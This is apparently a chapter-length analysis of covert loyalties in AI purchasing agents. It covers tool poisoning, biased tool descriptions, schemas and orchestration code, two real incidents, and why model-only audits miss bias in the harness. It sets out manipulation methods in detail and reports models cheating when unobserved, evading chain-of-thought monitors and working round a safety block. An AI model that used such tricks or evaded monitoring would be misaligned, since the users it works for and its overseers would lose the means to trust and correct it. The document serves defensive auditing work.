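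An earlier, exploratory round of Wang's experiments covered more models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the tool with a sales-heavy description 68% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 chose it 95% of the time, where 50% would have been neutral. Labelling the promoted tool "Sponsored" reduced its share by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models. A warning in the system prompt that some tools came from commercial partners shifted only Claude's choices, by 12 points.

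Descriptions may not even be the most influential part of a definition. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, varied one part at a time in experiments they ran in August and September 2026. The models were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They fitted each set of choices with a standard model of selection:

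Pr(tool i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the variant under test and 0 if it doesn't, γᵢ is the effect of the tool's place in the list, and β is the effect of the variant. If place made no difference, the variant would multiply the odds of choosing a tool that has it over one that doesn't by e^β. A β of about 2.2 multiplies the odds by nine, enough to raise a tool's share from 50% to 90%. Among the estimates distinguishable from zero, the median size was 3.82 for argument schemas, enough to multiply the odds by about 46, and 1.48 for server names. Tool names rarely mattered.

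The schemas differed only in how they represented the same information. Models generally preferred separate fields to one combined field. Renaming an email tool's "to" field so that it seemed to require an identifier cut the tool's share to between 1% and 10%, but the drop disappeared when both versions of the field had the same description. Someone could therefore make agents choose supplier B's ordering tool less often by giving its fields awkward names. Even an experienced reviewer would probably take this for clumsy engineering, because such differences are common. Li, Qiao and Gao counted 78 different sets of arguments among 169 published tools called "send_email".

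In one test, five models had to place an order. When two ordering tools differed only in name, all five models called the one listed first 92% to 100% of the time. A harness could therefore favour one provider by listing its tool first, without adding any suspicious wording.

The direction of this order effect is hard to predict. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time, but it always chose the first ordering tool in Li, Qiao and Gao's name comparison. The two set-ups differed in tasks and wording, so a bias measured in one harness is a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of the bias in another.

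### $80,000 in defensible orders

Suppose the company's agent places 1,000 orders of $200 each in a year, and A and B always make equal offers. At first, each supplier gets 500 orders. Then someone rewrites the description of A's ordering tool, and A's share rises from 50% to 90%, close to the change that Wang measured in GPT-5.4 mini. A now gets 900 orders, and the extra 400 move $80,000 from B to A.

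An employee who checked any single order would find an approved supplier, a fair price and prompt delivery, and so would have no reason to reject it.

The yearly total is more revealing. If the agent split equal offers at random, A's count would usually fall within about 30 orders of 500, so luck could not explain a count of 900. That count still would not show that anyone meant to favour A, because the harness might list A first. Judging by the ordering task, that alone could give A more than 90% of the orders.

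B's chances of recovering depend on who writes the definitions. If each supplier writes its own, B can add praise too. Wang analyses this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but when they all add it, they return to equal shares and have paid for the copywriting. If the firm that sells the agent writes both descriptions, B can't add praise to its own and may never see the text.

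### Instructions about other tools

A model chooses between tools partly by comparing their descriptions. A tool's description can also interfere with the use of unrelated tools. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a technique it called tool poisoning, which places instructions in a tool definition to redirect an agent that reads it. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes such instructions as "visible to the LLM, not normally displayed to users".

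In one demonstration, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained instructions for the model to read a private file and pass its contents as an extra argument. The user saw only the addition. In another, a tool that supplied a fact of the day changed the recipient of messages the agent sent through a separate WhatsApp tool.

A tool's description can affect how an agent uses other tools, because the harness puts all the definitions into the same request and nothing limits a description to its own tool. In a purchasing agent, the description of a currency converter could contain a rule about which supplier to enter in an order. The model might follow the rule without ever calling the converter. An auditor who read only the ordering tool's definition would find nothing wrong, and a log of tool calls would show only ordinary purchases.

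*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the first large benchmark for the problem, used 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. It reports 1,348 test cases, although its breakdown by type adds up to 1,497. Each case paired an ordinary user request with a poisoned tool definition written to make the model misuse a legitimate tool. An attack counted as successful only if the model produced the harmful call to the legitimate tool, so the poisoned tool itself never ran.

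Across 20 model settings, the attacks had an average success rate of 36.5%. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models rarely refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in fewer than 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the added text and carried out the user's request.

The most successful attack was also the one that matters most for the chairs. In it, the poisoned text changed one argument of a call that the user wanted anyway, and this worked 46.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.7% for attempts to trigger a separate, unrelated action during such a task. Wang, Gao and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder for a model to notice because the call still fits the request. For example, an order might go to A when the employee had asked for B.

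*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) studies implicit poisoning, where the model never calls the poisoned tool. It compares automatically generated tool descriptions with the handwritten ones from 548 MCPTox cases, in 12 model settings. The generated descriptions had their highest success rate, 84.2%, on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 48.2% for the handwritten ones. That comparison deserves some caution, because the MCPTox paper reported only 1.2% to 6.8% for the same model and type of attack. The two papers agree much more closely on o1-mini, where the automatic method raised the success rate from 59.5% to 82.9%.

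*MCP-ITP* also reports that a scanner flagged as few as 0.3% of the generated definitions. A different detection method caught 22% to 31% of them.

Both papers found that more capable models tended to be easier to poison, apparently because they followed instructions better. The models they tested have all been superseded, and later results have not shown the same pattern. In November 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli published tests of 18 models with 45 attack scenarios, using 11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain programming interface. Unlike the earlier benchmarks, their tests ran the tools and used a server to check whether any data arrived. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid tests overall, ranging from 49.7% for Amazon's Nova Pro to 0.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. They succeeded in 8 of 530 tests of Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused in 223, citing the poisoned description.

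Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes identified a tool's description as an injection and still made the harmful call. The attacks counted as successful also varied in severity. In about two thirds of them, the evidence was a call to the attacker's tool. The researchers confirmed that a secret had reached their server in only about an eighth.

The frameworks gave little protection, and none had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions. Attacks succeeded 23% to 26% of the time in nine of them. Two others did better by accident, Pydantic AI (16.6%) because it rejects tools with duplicate names and AG2 (4.6%) because it limits how tools run. The researchers also built a simple scanner for suspicious phrases, which rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions.

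A careful model has good reason to refuse to steal data, so an attacker may get further with a tool that appears only to add a step to the work. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied websites that offer tools directly to visiting agents. In its main experiment, a malicious tool's description presented it as a normal part of the workflow. GPT-5.4 called the tool in 78% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 38%, and each call sent task data to the attacker. The agents still completed the user's task in 81% of runs, so most users would have had no reason to complain.

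A further comparison tested parts of the definition separately. With neutral text, none of the three models called the malicious tool. A false read-only label, without a persuasive description, led the models to call it in 87% of runs on average. Changing only the argument schema led only Gemini to call the tool. An auditor should read a tool's labels as well as its description.

### What a schema allows

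A schema also determines which orders the model can express. Imagine now that the purchasing agent has one ordering tool for all suppliers, with fields for the item, quantity, supplier and delivery address. The person who writes its schema has several ways to favour A:

- **Default value.** The supplier field is optional, and an order that leaves it blank goes to A. The employee asked for "one of our approved suppliers", so the model may see no need to fill it in.
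- **Permitted values.** The field accepts A or "other", and "other" requires a written justification. B remains available, but A takes less work.
- **Required field.** Every order needs a vendor account number, and the company has one only for A. The model can't complete an order with B until somebody opens an account.
- **Missing tool.** The agent can order from A electronically and has no tool for ordering from B.

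A schema's list of permitted values constrains the model only if the model's provider or the harness rejects invalid calls. Otherwise, the list is just more text for the model to read. A default likewise has no effect until code fills in the missing value. Where software does enforce these rules, they apply to every order and leave the model nothing to refuse. They also have legitimate explanations, since purchasing departments do need account numbers and default suppliers.

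Models take account of what a tool's schema makes possible. In one of the email experiments by Li, Qiao and Gao, only one of the two tools could send a copy to a second person. When the request included a copy, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. This behaviour is sensible, but it would let a dishonest designer overcome the order effect. If companies often ask for delivery on a particular day, and only A's tool has a field for the date, A will get those orders even if B would also deliver on that day.

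When the right tool is missing, a model should stop and report the problem. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (2026) found that models often don't. Its example is a user who wants a refund from an agent that has only a tool for transferring money. If the details of the request fit the tool's arguments, models tend to call the tool even though it does something else. The paper calls this structural alignment bias and found it in five widely used models. In the same way, an employee who asked for chairs from B could end up with chairs from A, because the item, quantity and address would fit A's tool.

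Replacing a tool is more drastic than removing it. Lee and colleagues registered a malicious tool under a legitimate tool's name before the session began, and all three models called it every time because they had no alternative. The agents completed only 17% of their tasks, because the replacement broke the workflow at its first step. That failure came from the design of the test tool, and a replacement that placed a real order with A would still get the employee their chairs.

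Removing tools from an agent's list can also protect the user. In a small pilot experiment with one agent and six tasks, *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) compared ways of presenting tools to a model. Attacks hidden in tool results succeeded in 14.8% of runs when the tools were presented in the ordinary way. None succeeded when a program called a router first cut the list to two or three tools, mainly because this removed the tools the attacker needed.

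An attacker would then try to influence the router. When a poisoned tool's description included an instruction to select the tool for every task, a router based on a language model selected it for all 39 tasks. With two milder wordings, the router never selected it. Whoever controls the router can drop B's tool directly, without having to influence a model.

### From an outsider's attack to an operator's loyalty

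In most of this research, the attacker is an outsider, either a rival tool provider or a criminal with a malicious server. But someone who wants the agent to choose a particular tool may also work for the operator.

The findings on wording, order and schemas apply almost directly to operators. In those experiments the researchers wrote or arranged all the competing definitions, which puts them closer to an operator's position than an outsider's. The model receives the same text whoever wrote it. An operator might also succeed by putting an instruction in an unrelated tool's description, where an auditor would be less likely to look for it.

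The success rates for tool poisoning don't apply to operators. These rates measure how often an outsider with limited access can get a model to act against the user's obvious wishes. Shaikh and Montaruli assume that their attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's messages or the framework's code. An operator can change all three, and doesn't need to trick anyone into installing a server or get around the harness, because the operator runs the harness.

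The defences also depend on an honest operator. Neutral rewriting, phrase scanners and a shuffled tool list would all be part of the harness, so the operator could leave them out, or apply neutral rewriting to B's description but not A's. Pinning and signing can show that a definition has not changed since someone approved it, but not whether it was fair to begin with.

An operator can also settle for much less than an outsider usually wants. A well-trained model can refuse an instruction to send private files to a stranger. Calling a company "a trusted supplier with excellent service" gives the model nothing to refuse, but that small push is enough to decide between two equal offers. Claude Fable 5's 0.4% is therefore good evidence about theft but weak evidence about favouritism. The selection experiments used other models, but they suggest that resistance to one kind of influence may not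 extend to others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded least to Wang's sales text, and no single kind of praise had much effect on it. In the ordering task, it still chose the tool with separate fields 76% of the time, and otherwise took whichever came first.

The effect of subtle wording depends on the model, though, and an upgrade could weaken or even reverse it, so the operator would have to keep measuring A's share and adjusting the text. The definitions also remain in every request, where anyone able to capture the traffic can read them. An enforced default in the schema would be more dependable, because it sends every order with a blank supplier field to A whichever model is in use.

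## Loyalties carried out by orchestration code

The code that fills in a schema's default supplier is part of the ordinary software that runs before, between and after calls to the model. This software splits up tasks, shortens search results, corrects tool-call arguments, determines which orders need a signature and tidies the final report. Someone who wants orders to go to supplier A can write that preference into any of these steps, and it need never appear in the model's input.

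### Three suppliers out of ten

Suppose the company lets the agent search a catalogue for the 400 chairs instead of using only its two approved suppliers. Ten suppliers offer the same chair, with the same delivery date and guarantee, at different prices.

| Supplier | C | D | B | A | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chair | $138 | $141 | $144 | $150 | $153 | $155 | $158 | $161 | $166 | $170 |

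The harness sorts the ten offers and passes only three to the model. This is normal, because long results cost money and leave the model less room for other things. Barbaste and colleagues describe a similar step in the coding agent Aider, which ranks the parts of a project's source code by relevance to the conversation and by default sends an outline of about 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text).

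An unbiased sort by price would pass C, D and B to the model. The biased version always keeps A, discards every offer that beats it, and fills the other two places with the next cheapest, E and F. The model compares A, E and F, finds them equal in everything except price, and picks A. The company pays $60,000 for chairs that C would have sold it for $55,200.

The model has chosen honestly, so its reasoning contains no trace of the preference. An employee who read every line of it would find a correct comparison. If the employee asked whether A was the cheapest, the agent would answer yes, which would be correct given the information the model had.

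A captured request to the model would not help much either, since it would contain three offers and no sign that there had been ten. An investigator would need to compare the catalogue's original response with the list the harness put into the conversation. If the harness saved only the short list, the investigator would have to repeat the search or ask the catalogue's owner for its logs. Honest developers can make such filtering easier to notice by having the harness add "3 of 10 results", which gives the model a reason to request the rest.

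### From splitting the task to editing the report

Code may divide the work before the model looks at any supplier. Codex can start one subagent for each row of a table, require all of them to answer in the same format, and merge the answers. A purchasing harness could likewise assign a subagent to each of the ten suppliers. A biased harness would give those subagents unequal resources, such as different limits on turns or time. Gemini CLI limits its general-purpose subagent to 20 turns or 10 minutes. If the purchasing harness allowed 20 turns for supplier A and three for each of the others, the main model would receive one full report and nine unfinished ones, and would have a sound reason to prefer A.

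The code might also use a stronger model for A's subagent or give it better tools. Each subagent's starting log entry would show the difference if it recorded the task, model, tools and limits. Splitting can also distort a choice unintentionally. In one experiment, it removed some of the answer options.

Seven of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied shorten a conversation that reaches a set length by asking a model to summarise the older part. OpenCode can also delete old tool results, while keeping the most recent ones. A harness that always fetched B's quote first and A's last would therefore tend to lose B's details sooner, even if it had no rule about either supplier. A biased summary template could do this more directly, by asking for "reasons to stay with the current supplier". An investigator could find the loss by comparing the conversation before and after it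 was shortened. This is possible with Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, because it keeps the old conversation and links a new one to it.

Models often write tool arguments in slightly the wrong form, and harnesses repair them. For instance, Hermes turns the text "42" into the number 42. Mistral Vibe, a coding agent, lets users attach commands that rewrite a tool's inputs before the tool runs. In the chair example, a repair function might match supplier names against the company's records. If the model wrote "B Furniture" and the records held "B Furniture Ltd", a biased function could treat the name as unknown and substitute the default supplier, A. The log would need to keep both the model's original call and the arguments the tool received, because the repaired version alone would make it look as though the model had chosen A.

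Approval rules can favour a supplier without changing the model's choice. Suppose the harness automatically places orders of up to $75,000 with suppliers that have a track record, and asks a manager to sign any other order above $25,000. A $50,000 order for chairs from supplier A, which has a track record, is placed at once and arrives on time, while the same order from supplier B, which has none, waits for the manager's signature. An employee in a hurry soon learns to accept A. The two thresholds would be visible in the settings, and the approval log would record how long each supplier's orders had waited.

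Retries look even less suspicious. Networks fail, so Gemini CLI makes up to four attempts when a model's response breaks off. OpenHands, an open-source agent, can have a second model judge a finished run and send the agent back to work. A biased harness could try A's quote server four times and B's once, or request a second look only when the model chooses B.

That last trick is surprisingly strong. Say the model picks each of two equal suppliers half the time, and the harness discards a choice of B and asks again up to three times. If the attempts are independent, B gets the order only when the model picks it four times running:

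0.5⁴ = 0.0625

So A gets about 94% of the orders. If the harness saved only the last attempt, every saved conversation would show a model choosing freely. But the model provider's bill would include more calls than the saved conversations contain.

Finally, code may edit the model's answer before anyone reads it. It can put A at the top of the comparison or cut the sentence mentioning a cheaper offer from C. Pi, a small agent built around extensions, lets an extension intercept the raw response from the model's provider. An investigator would compare that response with the text on the employee's screen.

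The harness writes most of these records, so a dishonest operator could leave out the entries that matter. Honest logs also vary in quality. OpenHands saves every event to a permanent log, while Hermes has no append-only audit log. Records that someone else holds, such as the provider's bill or the order a supplier received, are harder to tamper with. An investigator who controls the harness can also replace its components one at a time to look for the biased step.

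### The Copilot tips

In a public case from March 2026, a harness added text to finished work. GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, offers an agent called Copilot that can work on pull requests, which are proposals to change a project's code. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026), a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked Copilot to correct a typo in a pull request. Copilot did so, but also added a line to the description recommending that people start Copilot tasks through Raycast, another company's program for launching apps and searching files.

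A search found the same sentence in more than 11,000 pull requests. The pages' underlying text also contained a hidden marker, "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS". The marker and the identical wording suggest that ordinary code pasted in a template, because the wording would probably have varied if the model had composed the sentence each time.

A wider count reached 1.5 million pull requests. heise's *Advertisement or tip?* credits this figure to the news site Neowin and lists other tips, which promoted using Copilot through Slack, Microsoft Teams and several code editors. After pavo-etc posted *Copilot edited an ad into my PR* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter linked to a search for the hidden marker that returned the 1.5 million results. Another objected that Copilot had created those pull requests itself, whereas a person had written the one in Manson's project. Neither the 11,000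 nor the 1.5 million figure counts only pull requests written by people.

GitHub blamed a "programming logic issue". According to Windows Latest (2026), it said the tips were meant only for pull requests that Copilot had created. On 24 March GitHub announced that users could call Copilot into an existing pull request, and the tips then appeared there too. Neowin's *GitHub Copilot ads in PRs were due to a "programming logic issue"* reports that Martin Woodward, GitHub's vice president for developer relations, said the Raycast tip had "surfaced more frequently than intended" and that GitHub had no formal advertising arrangement with partners such as Raycast. Raycast denied any joint marketing deal, according to Notebookcheck's *More than 11,000 GitHub projects affected*, and a Raycast employee wrote in the Hacker News thread that the team had learned of the tips there.

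The bug can explain only why the tips appeared in the wrong place, and GitHub did not claim that it explained why they existed. Tim Rogers, who works on Copilot's coding agent, said that GitHub had included the tips to teach developers new uses of the agent, and called this "the wrong judgement call". GitHub then removed the tips from all pull requests.

The case shows that a harness can add promotional text to people's work on a large scale, without the user requesting it and apparently without the model deciding to. It does not establish a covert loyalty, because anyone who opened one of the pull requests could read the tip, and GitHub's *Assign issues to Copilot coding agent from Raycast* (2026) had announced the connection between the two products in February. According to a commenter on Hacker News, the link in the tip led to GitHub's own documentation, so the main beneficiary was probably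 Copilot. There is no evidence that GitHub was secretly serving Raycast, or that the tips affected the code Copilot wrote.

The tips' visibility also led to their end. Copilot had been adding them since May 2025, according to one commenter, but the outcry came only after Manson found one in his own pull request and published a screenshot. If a purchasing harness cut C's cheaper offer from a report, the report would contain no visible sign of the omission.

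### The copied emails of postmark-mcp

A case from September 2025 involved real concealment. A developer published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package was an MCP server that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. The security company Koi found that its first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added a single line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public database OSV, confirms that the package became malicious in that version. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, which was impersonating its brand.

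As before, the model called the tool with a recipient, a subject and a text, and received a message that the email had been sent. The extra recipient appeared in neither the tool call nor the result, so even a loyal model would have helped leak the emails. The mail server's log did list the extra recipient, and Koi advised users to check it.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and took this to mean about 300 organisations. At 10 to 50 emails a day each, that would be 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi called these figures a guess. It sells a product for detecting such packages.

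The timing is also unclear. Koi portrayed a tool that had become part of developers' daily work before it became malicious, but ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September. If those dates are right, users could have relied on the 15 clean versions for only about two days.

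Postmark-mcp comes closer than the Copilot tips to the definition of a covert loyalty, because an agent that used it worked for its user and secretly for the package's developer too. But it was theft by an outside supplier, with no known political purpose, and it did not influence the agent's choices. The added line was also in the tool's own code, not in the orchestration code that called it. A harness could do the same thing just before calling a legitimate email tool, and the model would be equally unable to detect it.

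### Vendor names in Claude Code

The leak of Claude Code's source gave outsiders a chance to look for commercial favouritism in a major product. Ong and Vikati, in *Claude Code's Leak*, searched the code for the names of companies and found more than 120. Several lists give the companies on them a practical advantage:

- Claude Code shortens the output of 489 named tools to a neat summary on the user's screen. Other tools' output appears in full, often as raw data.
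- A list of 89 web addresses, mostly of technical documentation, marks pages that the agent may fetch without the user supplying a link.
- When a project contains signs of the hosting company Vercel, Claude Code suggests installing Vercel's plugin. No other outside company has a tip like this.

The code uses other lists to identify hosting platforms for Anthropic's usage statistics and to keep passwords and keys out of shared memory. Ong and Vikati conclude that "none of these change which tools Claude recommends".

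Ong and Vikati reached this conclusion by reading the code, so it means only that they found no rule telling Claude to prefer a listed company. It would take an experiment to learn whether the lists influence Claude indirectly. They suggest that easy access to a product's documentation could matter when Claude compares options. Their negative finding still deserves some weight, because their company offers to help toolmakers understand how they appear to AI agents and would have gained from a more dramatic result.

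As the list of shortened outputs suggests, the purchasing harness could also favour a supplier by influencing the person who approves the order. If it displayed A's quote as one clear line and B's as a page of raw data, the model would have no trouble reading both, but the employee would probably find A's easier to approve.

### How far code review helps

An engineer could object that orchestration code is only software. For decades, companies have used code review, in which a colleague reads each change before it takes effect, to guard against bugs and fraud.

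For explicit rules, the objection is largely right. Code that always keeps A has to identify A somehow, and a reviewer can test it without running a model by feeding it ten invented suppliers and checking which three it returns. The result will be the same every time, which isn't guaranteed with an instruction in a prompt. Reading the code also reveals false descriptions. OpenCode's editing tool, for instance, is described to the model as rejecting edits to files the model hasn't read, but Barbaste and colleagues found no such check in the code. Anyone who compared version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp with the previous version would easily have seen the line.

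Biased rankings also existed before AI agents, but an agent adds a written argument for the result. A buyer who reads a careful and sincere case for A has less reason to wonder what was left out than one who sees only a ranked list.

Code review protects the customer only if the reviewers are independent of whoever wants to favour A. If the firm that sells the agent is behind the preference, the reviewers are its own staff, and the customer can't check the code if the source is closed. Claude Code is closed, and outsiders could study its source only because of an accident. GitHub's command-line version of Copilot and xAI's Grok Build are also closed. Google developed Gemini CLI in the open, but in May 2026 it announced a move to a closed successor, Antigravity CLI, and in June it ended Gemini CLI's service for consumers. Open code can also be too long to read in full, as with Codex, which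 has about 1.1 million lines.

Even the full source code may leave out the values that decide the outcome. Codex downloads its prompts and its settings for reasoning and tools from OpenAI's servers while it is in use, so OpenAI can change its behaviour without releasing a new version. Barbaste and colleagues compared releases from April and July 2026 and found that behavioural rules were moving from prompts into configuration. A purchasing harness might contain a line that sorts suppliers by weights from the harness vendor's server. A reviewer would rightly approve that line, but the vendor could change the weights the next day for a single customer. Only a log of the downloaded settings would show which weights the agent had used for a given order.

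Reviewers also tend to look at one change at a time. If GitHub's account is correct, the Copilot tips resulted from two features that each worked as planned on their own, and nobody caught their combined effect before it reached users.

The hardest case for a reviewer is a ranking rule with a respectable purpose. Suppose the purchasing code discards any offer more than 5% below the median price, on the grounds that very cheap suppliers may fail to deliver. The median of the ten chair offers is $154, halfway between E's $153 and F's $155, so the cutoff is $146.30. The rule removes C, D and B. Sorting the remaining offers strictly by price then passes on A, E and F, the same three as the crude rule that always kept A.

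No line of this code mentions A. If A knows the rule and can roughly estimate its rivals' prices, it can bid just above the cutoff, while rivals who don't know the rule lose orders by bidding too low. A reviewer who tested the code would find that it worked as documented. To tell a cautious purchasing department from one that was helping A, an investigator would need to know who chose the 5%, why they chose it, and whether A knew about it. The investigator would also need the discarded offers from many searches, which the harness may not have saved.

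## Why audits of the model alone miss a loyalty in the harness

A company that can't read its purchasing agent's code can often still learn a great deal about the model inside it. The large AI companies publish long reports on how they tested their models, and government institutes and research groups run their own tests. But finding nothing alarming in these reports doesn't rule out a hidden preference for supplier A in the company's agent, because the testers ran the model in a different harness.

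### One model in two harnesses

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, describe an agentic system with a short formula:

S = (M, H, E)

M is the model, H the harness, and E the environment, which is everything the agent's actions can change. In their benchmark, E is a folder of office files, and in the chair example it would be the suppliers' order systems. Because H controls what the model can see and do, the same model can pose different risks in different harnesses. For instance, a model can't damage a file if the harness doesn't give it write access.

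Now take two purchasing agents that use the same model. One has a fair harness, H₁, and splits equal offers evenly. The other has a harness, H₂, that contains a biased rule and gives A 90% of the orders. A model-only audit examines the model outside both of them, so the auditor has to supply some other harness, H′, and a test environment, E′. The result then depends on three things:

result = f(M, H′, E′)

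Neither H₁ nor H₂ appears in this expression, so both agents get the same audit result (apart from random variation between runs), even though one sends A almost twice as many orders as the other.

A pass should not even make the company slightly more confident in its harness. Suppose it puts the chance of a disloyal harness at 5%, and let q be the probability that this model passes the audit. Since q is the same whichever harness the company has, Bayes' rule gives

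P(disloyal harness | pass) = 0.05q / (0.05q + 0.95q) = 0.05

After auditing the model alone, the company may have learned that nobody trained a loyalty into the model, but it still doesn't know whether there is one in the harness.

Anthropic openly sells two products built on the same underlying model, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of the shared model without those safeguards would give the same result for both products, even though they treat some requests differently.

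The choice of H′ also affects what the auditor learns about the model, since nobody can observe M by itself. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it calls very tentative, on a task where Fable 5.2 often cheated. Adding one line that described the environment as part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Two auditors could thus report quite different levels of honesty for Fable 5.2 because their test set-ups differed by one sentence.

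H′ can also make a model look safe by leaving it unable to do its tasks. For example, a model without a working order tool can't place a bad order. Bisconti and colleagues therefore advise checking a low rate of unsafe outcomes against how well the model does harmless tasks in the same set-up.

None of this applies once an auditor runs the model inside the real harness, with tools that behave like the real ones. Whether an audit is model-only depends on how the auditor sets it up, and some methods make it easier to include the real harness than others.

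### What each audit method examines

| Method | Input | What it can find | Is the real harness present? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning the model | The auditor's prompts and the model's answers | Biases that show in ordinary answers; confessions | No, the auditor writes the system prompt |
| Automated auditing, e.g. with Petri | Generated scenarios, often with simulated tools | Misconduct that develops over a long conversation | Not unless the auditor loads the real prompts and tools |
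| Interpretability | The model's internal activity as it processes a text | Traces of trained knowledge or aims | At most its text, if the auditor uses captured requests |
| Inspecting training data | The examples that shaped the model | Examples that teach a loyalty | No |
| Reading the reasoning | What the model writes before it answers | Stated intentions | Yes in live use, but only the part the model can see |

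The best evidence on the first three methods comes from models that researchers deliberately trained to have loyalties and other behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Each behaviour appears in four models, because the team combined two ways of training it in with two ways of training the model not to admit it.

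The auditor was also an AI agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write system prompts and hold conversations, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one other kind of tool. It investigated each model 16 times per configuration and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

When the auditor could only question the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. It did best on behaviours such as flattery, which are visible in ordinary replies even when the model never confesses. The three most successful configurations added a helper model that wrote many varied prompts at once, and succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of investigations.

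Success rates varied widely around these averages. The best configuration succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from sample conversations and had also received the stronger training against confessing. More capable investigators than Haiku 4.5 might do better. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, open models can already be trained to have loyalties that evade black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs.

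Even a behaviour in the weights may need the right prompt to appear. Sheshadri and colleagues told every model in its system prompt that it was PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant. The models trained on documents had learned that PRISM-4 behaves in a certain way. An auditor who didn't know to include that name might have found less.

Petri is an auditing agent that expands short seed instructions into long conversations with the model under test. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its first version with 106 seeds and gave their investigator the 50 most suspicious transcripts. The investigator's success rate was 30.9%, slightly lower than without Petri, but it succeeded on different behaviours. With Petri, it recognised undue deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17, and a concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. The standard seeds mostly give the model chances for high-stakes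 sabotage, so they are a poor guide to other behaviours.

An auditor could write a seed instruction that has the agent buy office chairs. But if a language model simulates the quotes tool, as in some audits with Petri, that model makes up the quotes. The real harness's code for sorting and discarding offers never runs, so the audit can't catch it dropping supplier C's cheaper chairs.

Five of the configurations gave the auditor interpretability tools, which read or alter the model's internal activity. On average, these tools raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, and made almost no difference for conversation-trained ones. One technique, which pushed the model's activity towards honesty, cut the success rate across all models to 22.3%.

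Three of the five tools used activity that the team had recorded while the model processed 50 generic prompts. An auditor who had captured the purchasing agent's requests could run the model on those requests instead, and might see it respond to a line about supplier A. This would bring some of the harness into the audit, but it would not reveal that the harness had removed an offer before sending the request or changed the supplier's name after receiving the reply.

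Someone with access to the training data could have caught many of the AuditBench behaviours by reading it. For the conversation-trained models, half of the 6,000 conversations that instilled the behaviour openly demonstrated it. But the person who favours A writes the tie-break rule into the purchasing agent's prompt after the model is trained, so the training data contains no example of the rule.

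Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and a second model can monitor it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that also reads the model's inputs, its tool calls and their results. OpenAI applies it to all tool-using work that Astra does for outside customers. This monitor therefore reads text from the real harness, which is unusual.

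The monitor looks for misbehaviour by the model, though. If the harness passes on only A, E and F, and the model sincerely picks A as the cheapest of the three, the model has not misbehaved. If the prompt contained a line about A, the monitor could in principle detect it, but could not determine whether the company had approved it.

When Astra misbehaved, its chain of thought also contained less incriminating information than those of earlier models. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write much less, and it occasionally escaped detection that way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays from OpenAI's highlights that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

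### How much of the product the system cards test

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the conditions of many of its tests, which range from the nearly bare model to something close to a finished product.

When OpenAI tested whether Astra respects restrictions, it left out the wider safeguards that surround the model in use. One test begins just after Auto-review has blocked an action. Auto-review is a part of Codex in which a second model vets risky commands. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. The deception tests left out the standard developer prompt that all of OpenAI's own products include to discourage deception. Omitting the prompt is a reasonable way to measure the model's own tendencies,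 but the results describe a configuration that users of those products never encounter.

OpenAI published results for office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when it must stop for the user's approval, such as before a purchase. The table shows the rate of unauthorised transactions.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
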